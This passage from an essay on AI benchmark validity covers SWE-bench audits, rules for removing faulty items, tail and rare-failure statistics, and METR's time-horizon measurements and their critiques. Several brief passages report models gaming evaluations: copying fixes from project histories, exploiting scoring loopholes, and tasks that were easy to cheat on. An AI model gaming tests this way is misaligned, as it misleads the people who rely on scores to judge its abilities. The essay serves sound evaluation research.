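|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The task describes one bug, but the tests also check fixes for two others |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, have serious flaws. Those 82 are 59.4% of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, but that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked those tasks because a strong model had trouble with them. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

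Surprising successes deserve as much scrutiny as surprising failures, because some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the real software had added this parameter around a certain version. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark.

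OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited it too, using automated screening, AI agents and human reviewers, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks.

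Vendrow and colleagues started from tasks that models had failed, as did the SWE-bench Verified audit. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good work, but it misses tests that accept bad work because nobody reviews the passes. Cleaning a benchmark this way tends to raise scores even when both kinds of fault are equally common. Reviewing a random sample of passes as well would show how common false passes are.

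### Using model results to find suspicious items

Reading every item takes a lot of work, and on a benchmark scored right or wrong, the influence formula doesn't show which failures to read first. Another sign that an item may need checking is that stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, screened for such items. They ranked six models by overall performance on a benchmark, ran each one 20 times on every item, and flagged items where the success rate fell from weaker to stronger models by more than chance would likely explain.

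The share of flagged items depended heavily on the benchmark and on the models. It ranged from 3.8% on GSM8K with one family of models to 57.6% on the science benchmark GPQA. With a mixed group of models, the share on GSM8K was 28.1%.

A flag is a reason to read an item, not proof that the item is faulty. The method can falsely flag up to 5% of sound items, so a flag rate of 3.8% could be entirely false alarms. A high rate may also mean that the models have different strengths. If one model is better overall but worse at chemistry, the method will flag many sound chemistry questions.

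### Deciding what to remove

A builder who decides case by case, with the scores in view, can steer the result without meaning to. The safer course is to write the rules before anyone sees the scores. The rules might look like this:

| Cause | Action |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Correct it and rescore every model |
| Grader that rejects correct work or accepts bad work | Repair it and rescore every model |
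| Ambiguous or impossible task | Remove it for every model |
| Crash that the model did not cause | Run the task again, with the same limit on reruns for every model |
| Model that exploited the scoring | Count a failure, close the loophole and rerun every model |
| Real failure | Keep it |

Timeouts need a separate rule. A run may time out because a server was overloaded or because the model kept repeating steps without making progress, and only the second is the model's failure.

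The rules have to cover every model equally, as an invented example shows. Models A and B each solve 140 of 200 tasks, and a faulty grader wrongly fails each of them on 8 tasks, but not the same 8. A's developer reviews A's failures, finds the 8 faulty tasks and removes them.

| | Tasks | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 200 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Remove faulty tasks that A failed | 192 | 72.9% | 68.8% |
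| Remove faulty tasks that either failed | 184 | 71.7% | 71.7% |

Every task the developer removed was faulty, but A still gained an unearned 4-point lead. Reviewing both models' failures prevents this. It also helps if the reviewers don't know which model failed a task or how removing it would change the ranking.

The builder should publish the scores before and after the removals, along with a list of the removed items and the reasons for removing them. Readers can then see whether the ranking of the models depends on the exclusions. Some faults are found only after the results are in, when it is too late to write a removal rule in advance. In those cases, publishing both sets of scores is the main protection against a biased choice of which items to remove.

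Removing ambiguous tasks also excludes the vague requests that real users often send. If a claim covers such requests, it is better to keep the tasks and let the grader accept any reasonable interpretation or a request for clarification.

No rule should remove an item merely because its error is large. Suppose a model that calculates drug doses is within 1% of the right dose in 999 of 1,000 cases and gives ten times the right dose in the other. A trimmed mean would exclude that case and make the model look excellent, even though the tenfold error is the main thing a hospital needs to know about the model.

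### Measuring the worst results

Since real failures stay in the benchmark, the report needs tail measures, which are numbers that make those failures visible. A percentile is the value that a given share of results do not exceed, so if the 95th percentile error is 20 minutes, 95% of errors are 20 minutes or less. The mean of the worst 5% is the average of the other 5% of errors, which are the largest.

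In another invented example, two models each make 200 forecasts. Their 190 smallest errors are identical, and the largest of these is 20 minutes. Model A's ten largest errors are 21, 22, 23 and so on up to 30 minutes. Model B's are the same, except that the largest is 480 minutes instead of 30.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 20 | 20 |
| 99th percentile | 28 | 28 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 25.5 | 70.5 |
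| Worst error | 30 | 480 |

Neither percentile reflects the difference, because a percentile only marks where the tail begins, but the mean of the worst 5% does. A percentile suits a promise such as "95% of deliveries arrive within 20 minutes of the forecast", where every miss counts the same. When the size of the miss matters, the mean of the worst 5% is more suitable.

Tail measures use few items, so they are much less certain than an ordinary mean. With 200 forecasts, the mean of the worst 5% averages only ten numbers, and one faulty item can badly distort it. The worst items therefore need the most careful reading.

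### When nothing went wrong

A benchmark may contain no failures of the kind that matters most. That doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For 300 trials:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.0099, or about 1%

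A good shortcut is 3/n, often called the rule of three.

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses, so 300 trials without a failure are weak evidence that a popular product is reliable. The trials must also be independent. If they are repeated runs of only 25 scenarios, the upper limit on the failure rate could be as high as 11%.

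The same arithmetic gives the number of items needed to set a reliable upper limit on a percentile. In a random sample of 299 items, there is a 95% chance that the largest error exceeds the true 99th percentile, so that error can serve as the upper limit. With 100 items, the chance is only 63%.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Three million trials are often too expensive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring its chance of producing a dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that gets a safe answer on one run may still have a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a dangerous one on the next. Researchers can estimate this probability by running the same prompt many times or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each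 word.

The forecast then works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts, from 100 to 1,000 in most of the experiments, and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Fit a straight line that relates this score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a much smaller share. The prompt that ranks first among 100,000 corresponds to a share of 1 in 100,000.

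The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is 0.75.

| Prompts | −log p for the riskiest | Its chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
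| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the highest among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten highest. This is an advantage in a safety test, where a low forecast gives false reassurance.

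A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Many of the true probabilities were so small that even an error of many times their size made little practical difference, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. In a smaller and more realistic test, which sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of failure.

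Small chances add up across prompts, so the total risk can be high even when no single prompt looks risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, again more accurately than the simpler method did.

The forecasts depend on three assumptions. The test prompts must be drawn at random from the same source as the prompts in real use. The ten highest scores must already lie on the straight part of the curve, which a small or unlucky sample may not reach. And the line must stay straight over the whole range of the forecast. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three powers of ten, from hundreds of prompts to hundreds of thousands, whereas a popular service handles billions.

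The assumption about where the prompts come from is most doubtful when people are trying to cause the failure, because attackers change their prompts once they learn what works. A developer worried about attackers also has to search for failures on purpose, though such a search can turn up prompts so strange that no user would ever send them.

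## Testing whether the result holds on other tasks

Calculations on a benchmark's own results can't show how a model would do on items from elsewhere, so that requires further tests. The table lists four kinds of test from least to most changed, with each row adding to the changes above it.

| Test | What is new | What a stable result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New runs on the same items | The model's answers | A lucky run |
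| New items from the same source | The items | Memorised answers, or a lucky set of items |
| Items from a different source | The authors, the format or the selection rules | Dependence on the habits of one source |
| Results in real use | The working conditions | A gap between tests and work |

Running the tests in this order helps to show where the score drops. In an invented example, a model solves 80% of the issues in a coding benchmark and 79% on a rerun. It solves 65% of newer issues from the same repositories, 61% of issues from other public repositories, and 40% of a company's own issues. The 14-point drop on newer issues suggests that the model had memorised some of the old ones, or that the newer ones are harder. The 21-point drop at the company suggests a problem with the company's code or way of working. A team that tested only at the company could decide whether to buy the model,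 but wouldn't know why the published score was twice as high.

### What next year's exam can show

Next year's AIME will have 30 problems that today's models can't have memorised from the exam, but it will have the same format, the same kind of problem-setters and the same selection rules as this year's. Comparing scores across the two years therefore tests for memorisation and shows how much scores vary from one exam to the next. It doesn't test wider mathematical ability, because a model that couldn't write a single proof could do equally well every year.

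Even the test for memorisation is weak with so few problems. Suppose a model solves 24 of 30 problems one year and 19 the next. The drop is 17 points with a standard error of about 11, so the 95% interval runs from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 39. The second year's problems may also have been harder.

Other models' or people's scores on the same two exams help show how much of a model's drop is due to a harder exam. If a model's score falls by 30 points while similar models' scores fall by 10, the other 20 points need a different explanation, such as that model having trained on the older exam. MathArena's 2025 paper used human contestants' scores to make this comparison and found strong signs that the 2024 AIME had leaked into models' training data. Using a recent exam doesn't fully prevent this problem, because problem-setters sometimes write a problem that resembles one already online.

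MathArena's researchers also showed how much results could depend on the exam. In spring 2025, they had models write proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the marks and every other model got less than 5%, although several of them could solve most of that year's AIME problems. Models soon improved, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Comparing results from one AIME to the next would not have revealed the initial weakness in writing proofs or the later improvement.

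### Rebuilt test sets

The classic study of new items from the same source used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image-recognition models throughout the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed largely the same. A model that was 1 point better than another on the old photographs was typically about 1.1 points better on the new ones. These gains should have shrunk on the new photographs if developers had merely tuned their models to the old test.

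Recht and colleagues selected photographs for the new test using paid workers' judgements of whether each one showed its category. When they chose only the photographs that workers agreed on most, models scored slightly higher than on the original test. In a 2020 reanalysis, Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that noise in the workers' judgements had made the main new set harder than intended. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop in scores remained unexplained. A drop on a rebuilt test is therefore poor evidence of memorisation until someone has checked that the new items are as hard as the old ones.

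*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) raises the same difficulty with software tasks. Its 1,319 tasks come from GitHub issues opened since 2024. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of them, compared with 43% on SWE-bench Verified. Memorisation may explain part of the gap, but the new tasks also came from 93 repositories instead of 12 and had not been through the human review that removed unclear tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A cleaner test would first use new issues from the same 12 repositories, reviewed in the same way, and then add other repositories.

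### A change of source in medicine

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases from two sources. The AI and the physicians worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians could use reference materials on the cases that came from a journal.

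| Source of cases | AI correct | Physicians correct | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The AI led on both the journal cases and the typical cases, so it would also lead on any mixture of the two. Its lead was 14 points smaller on the typical cases, and 11 of those points came from the physicians doing better. Journals tend to publish cases because they are unusual, so journal cases are a bad guide to how far an AI would outperform a doctor on an ordinary shift.

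The AI's score barely changed, which is a little surprising if the emergency cases were easier. It may have benefited from seeing published cases in training, or the right diagnosis may be less certain in ordinary emergencies. The four percentages don't show whether either explanation is right, or how the AI would perform in real use, where patients forget symptoms and test results arrive late.

### How METR measures a time horizon

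The most closely studied case of a result changing with its tasks comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR tests AI agents mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and it reports a time horizon for each model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it would complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

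1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program normally scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, t.
4. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

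The curve has two parameters, a and b:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). If a is 4.2, b is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For an 80% chance the log-odds must be 1.39, which gives a horizon of 26 minutes.

Both horizons depend on the same a and b, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) acknowledges that improving at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because its successes on those tasks flatten the whole curve.

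A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How a larger suite changed the trend

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision of its task suite that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. All the new tasks came from HCAST, a collection METR was already using, so this was close to a test on new items from the same source. The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, of six models before and after the revision.

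| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The doubling time of the best horizon, measured on data since 2023, dropped from 165 to 131 days, which raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

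METR had also moved to different software for running the tests, so it checked how much of the change came from that. It reran five models on the old tasks with the new software, and three models on the new tasks with both. These are the horizons in minutes for the three models that went through every combination:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
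|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the old tasks with the new software. METR attributes this to the instructions and tools that the software gives a model. For o3, the new tasks more than made up for the loss. Across all the models, METR concludes that most of the change comes from the tasks and from chance, and relatively little from the software.

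The new doubling time is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as METR points out, the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks were carried over. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, so the revised suite probably measures a slightly different quantity. METR still considers the revised suite better, which is reasonable, since many of the tasks it changed or removed were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on.

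### Why one interval ran from 5 to 66 hours

Doubling the number of long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. But the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was imprecise again. METR measured it at about 14.5 hours in February 2026, and a correction to the analysis in March lowered this to about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the top at 5.5 times the corrected estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally.

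To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the longest tasks take people about 30 hours. The interval's upper bound of 66 hours therefore comes from extending the curve beyond METR's longest tasks.

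One task can change a horizon estimate considerably. In an invented, simplified example, the horizon depends on ten 16-hour tasks, and the curve's slope, b, is 0.6. With five successes, the horizon is 16 hours. A sixth success raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.41, which increases the horizon by 0.41/0.6 = 0.68 doublings, to about 26 hours. With four successes, it would be 10 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task from the real suite could change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

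Choices in the analysis also matter more in this range. The March correction fixed a mistake in METR's use of regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. In May, METR warned that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. It may also be hard to find someone with the right skills who can take a month off to do it. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite.

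METR published a new set of results on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The same article reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The growth therefore seems to hold after a second change of tasks, at least where a computer can check the answers. It is riskier to compare one model's time horizon from before the update with another's from after it, because January's revision alone changed GPT-5's by 55%.

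### Whether every doubling means the same

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which was the same for every model and could rise more steeply in some places than in others.

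The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI models than a 2-minute one. As an example with invented numbers, difficulty might rise by 1 unit each time task length doubles on the straight part and by 0.2 units on the flat part. A model would then have to improve by about 0.7 units to go from 3 minutes to 30, and by 3.3 units to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two jumps look the same size on METR's chart because each is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings.

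Nguyen and Fithian also fitted each version of the curve to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their flexible curve did better on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. The advantage came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided. The correction therefore matters more for GPT-4 and its contemporaries than for current models. Knowing whether GPT-4's horizon is 3.6 or 8.5 minutes doesn't help much in predicting which tasks it can do, because both values lie on the flat stretch of the curve.

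Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They found that the models' underlying ability scores, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduce METR's published trend. So the chart may record general ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. They also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest tasks, where no one has data.

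*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares four statistical models that fit the January data about equally well. The models give similar estimates for the past but widely different forecasts, so a good fit to past results can't show which forecast to trust.

### Errors in the human times

METR's intervals allow for the choice of tasks and for variation between runs, but treat each task's human time as exact. Yet people typically made only about four attempts at a task, and for 29% of the tasks an expert's figure stands in for measured times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, worked out in November how much this matters:

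| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Intervals for the horizons widen by 14% |
| Shift all human times by the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Count people's failed attempts as well | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

A factor of 2.3 would turn a 12-hour horizon into about 5 hours or 28 hours. Counting failed attempts raises the horizons, because a person who gave up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, and leaving that person out makes the task look shorter than it is.

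The doubling time is so robust because an error that changes every task's time by the same factor cancels out. In an invented example, the best horizon rises from 10 minutes to 640 in two years, which is six doublings, or one every 122 days. If the true human times are half of those recorded, the horizons become 5 and 320 minutes, which is still six doublings. But if the recorded times are right for short tasks and four times too long for long ones, the horizon rises only from 10 minutes to 160, which is four doublings, or one every 183 days.

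Critics and defenders therefore need to argue about errors that vary with task length. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such errors are likely. METR recruited testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, paid them by the hour, and often gave them tasks outside their speciality. When METR's own engineers fixed issues in code they maintained, they were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. Witkin expects familiarity to save more time on long tasks, which would mean the real doubling time is longer.

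Other errors would make growth look slower than it is. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit, which exaggerates the length of short tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would have made long tasks look too short. Nobody outside METR can measure that effect without data on who did which task.

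METR says its human times are probably too long, because professionals normally know more about their work than the testers knew about these tasks. It recommends treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, which answers the complaint about experts if readers follow the advice. If an AI model is replacing an engineer who knows the code, a 12-hour task could correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of that engineer's work, given the 5- to 18-fold difference. With a doubling time of 131 days, AI models would need 10 to 18 months to make up that difference, so the correction greatly affects claims about current models but only modestly changes a forecast for the next decade.

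Part of the dispute is about what the human standard should be. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with human success rates instead of a fixed 50%, and argues that the fixed threshold understates progress. It concedes that horizon estimates are quite sensitive to the human data. Using a stronger human baseline moves its estimate of when models match people from early to late 2026. The horizon in the title, over 800,000 years, is best read as a warning about extending such curves.

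### From tidy tasks to real work

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's original 2025 paper says that its tasks have automatic scoring, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in settings that don't change unless the agent acts. METR's researchers scored the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model then available solved more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks that should have been the paper's main result. He also found that many task families in the original suite might have leaked into training data. Of the 35 he could identify, 11 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions.

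METR agrees with much of this. On its page of current estimates, it says that the tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It adds that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. The 30% figure is also old, since it describes models from early 2025 and before.

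METR's best evidence against the charge of narrowness is a 2025 study that estimated horizons in other fields. It found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differed greatly in length. In a comment on Transformer, the publication that carried his article, Witkin replied that the study's benchmarks don't provide independent support because many of their human times are guesses and AI companies train heavily for all of them. Nguyen and Fithian add that the measure itself doesn't always transfer. A time horizon has little meaning where long tasks aren't reliably harder than short ones, and in METR's own tests on understanding videos, human time poorly predicted AI success. A later study of a broad range of workplace tasks also found a weak relationship between the two.

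The November update includes tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. On evaluation design, METR places newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The scale has too few steps to give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

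Epoch AI gives a plausible reason for the gap. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Results from real use mostly support the critics. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

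Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, at 80% success, the METR horizons of current models are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are probably less reliable than they look. Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons instead of using measured ones, and METR's two-parameter curve determines the 80% horizon less well than the 50% horizon. In Moss's reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in subject, scoring and how much background the work requires, so the ratios don't show which difference matters most. Having the same people time and score a random sample of real tasks by METR's method would help separate these explanations.

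## Matching the claim to the evidence

Many critics of METR's time horizons object more to the conclusions people draw than to the measurements. The same score can support a narrow claim without supporting a broad one. For example, the table lists four claims someone might make if a model solved 24 of 30 competition problems, or 80%.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Commonest gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 80% on these 30 problems | The model's version and settings, the scoring rule, and a check for wrong answer keys and crashed runs | Nobody read the failures |
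| It would score about 80% on similar problems | Problems that are new to the model and resemble random draws from a stated source pool, plus a confidence interval | There is no interval, or it treats a convenience sample as a random one |
| It is good at mathematics | Results from other sources and on the kinds of work that the pool leaves out | The pool contains no proofs |
| It will perform well in use | Results under working conditions, the cost of its errors, and a comparison with the alternative | Nobody measured what happened in use |

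The top two rows of the table correspond to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Statistics can largely bridge the gap between these two, but not the gaps further down the table.

### Every step needs its own support

Educational testers have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. A college that selects students by exam score assumes that applicants would get similar scores on another version of the exam, that the exam covers what students need to know, and that the highest scorers should get the places. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right.

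Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, therefore treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, so one exam can be valid for one purpose and not for another. His approach has two parts. One states the intended conclusion and everything that would have to be true for it to follow from the score, and the other examines the evidence for each of those conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this to AI benchmarks in four steps:

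1. State the intended conclusion, including how far it reaches.
2. List the conditions that would make each step towards it valid.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence, then go through the steps again.

They borrow Kane's comparison with a bridge, which one failed span can make impossible to cross even if the rest are sound. Effort should therefore go to the weakest part of the argument. For the claim about mathematics, that is the lack of proofs, which more reruns would not fix.

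### From Olympiad problems to reasoning

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims about a system that accurately solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The first is that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, and the second is that it has reached a human expert's level of mathematical reasoning.

Accuracy on textbook questions is what they call a criterion, meaning something that people can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that someone has to define and then measure through indirect signs. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. For the claim about reasoning, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest questions like these:

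| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Content | Do IMO problems cover enough of what reasoning involves? |
| Criterion | Do IMO scores predict results on other accepted tests of reasoning? |
| Construct | Do the problems measure all of reasoning, and nothing else? |
| External | Does the skill carry over to other problems in other formats? |
| Consequential | Would a focus on IMO scores lead developers to neglect other kinds of reasoning? |

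Salaudeen and colleagues say that IMO problems often involve undergraduate techniques such as linear algebra, and so consider the textbook claim reasonable. Their premise is doubtful, since the contest is for school students and its problems are meant to be solvable without university mathematics. But the textbook claim is easy to check, because anyone with the textbook can give the system the questions. No single test like this exists for the claim about expert reasoning. That claim may be true of a particular system, but most of the evidence would have to come from other work, such as original research.

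Some arguments also use a construct to connect a benchmark result to a claim that could be tested directly. For example, someone might say that IMO success shows mathematical reasoning, and that a system with mathematical reasoning must be able to do linear algebra. Both steps need support, but testing the system on linear algebra would make them unnecessary.

Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against discarding a benchmark because it can't support the broadest claim. Accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is good evidence of how well a model solves competition problems, even though it is weak evidence of common sense.

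### ImageNet supports rankings better than scores

Between 2010 and 2015, researchers reduced the error rate on the ImageNet Challenge from 28.2% to 3.57%, and many took this as progress on image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide that inference into three steps.

| Step | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| To new photographs collected in the same way | Models kept their order on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set | Their scores fell, though partly because the new set was harder |
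| To other image benchmarks | 16 models kept almost the same order on other tasks | Scores can drop sharply after small changes to the pictures |
| To image classification itself | The 1,000 categories came mostly from a random draw of over 5,000 | Each picture has one label, though about 20% of pictures fit several |

The scoring rule is a weak point in the last step. A model gets credit if the official label is among its five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guessed that breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan would get full marks, while one that named two other breeds of schnauzer and a street sign in the background would get none.

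Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is poor evidence for how often a model will misclassify pictures elsewhere, but much better evidence for how models rank. The size of the gap between two models is less certain than which one is ahead. When experts allowed several correct labels per picture, the gaps between models shrank.

### Are life outcomes unpredictable?

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers wanted to draw a conclusion from low scores. The organisers used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 US families for 15 years, and asked participants to predict six outcomes for the 15-year-old children and their households, such as school grades and material hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best of 160 submissions scored 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost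 a job.

Freiesleben and Zezulka find that these results give good support to the claim that models would do badly on similar families, because the organisers scored the models on unpublished data. Support is weaker for broader claims, such as that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. A later study of people in their 40s reached 0.53 for hourly wages, so some life outcomes are easier to predict. The families in the survey were also poorer than average and lived in large cities.

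To show that an outcome is unpredictable, researchers also have to rule out inadequate data as the reason models predict it poorly. The survey had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, which makes it hard to learn which ones matter. It also missed important facts, such as the support from people outside the immediate family that helped one child get better grades than predicted. Researchers learned of this support by interviewing 40 of the families.

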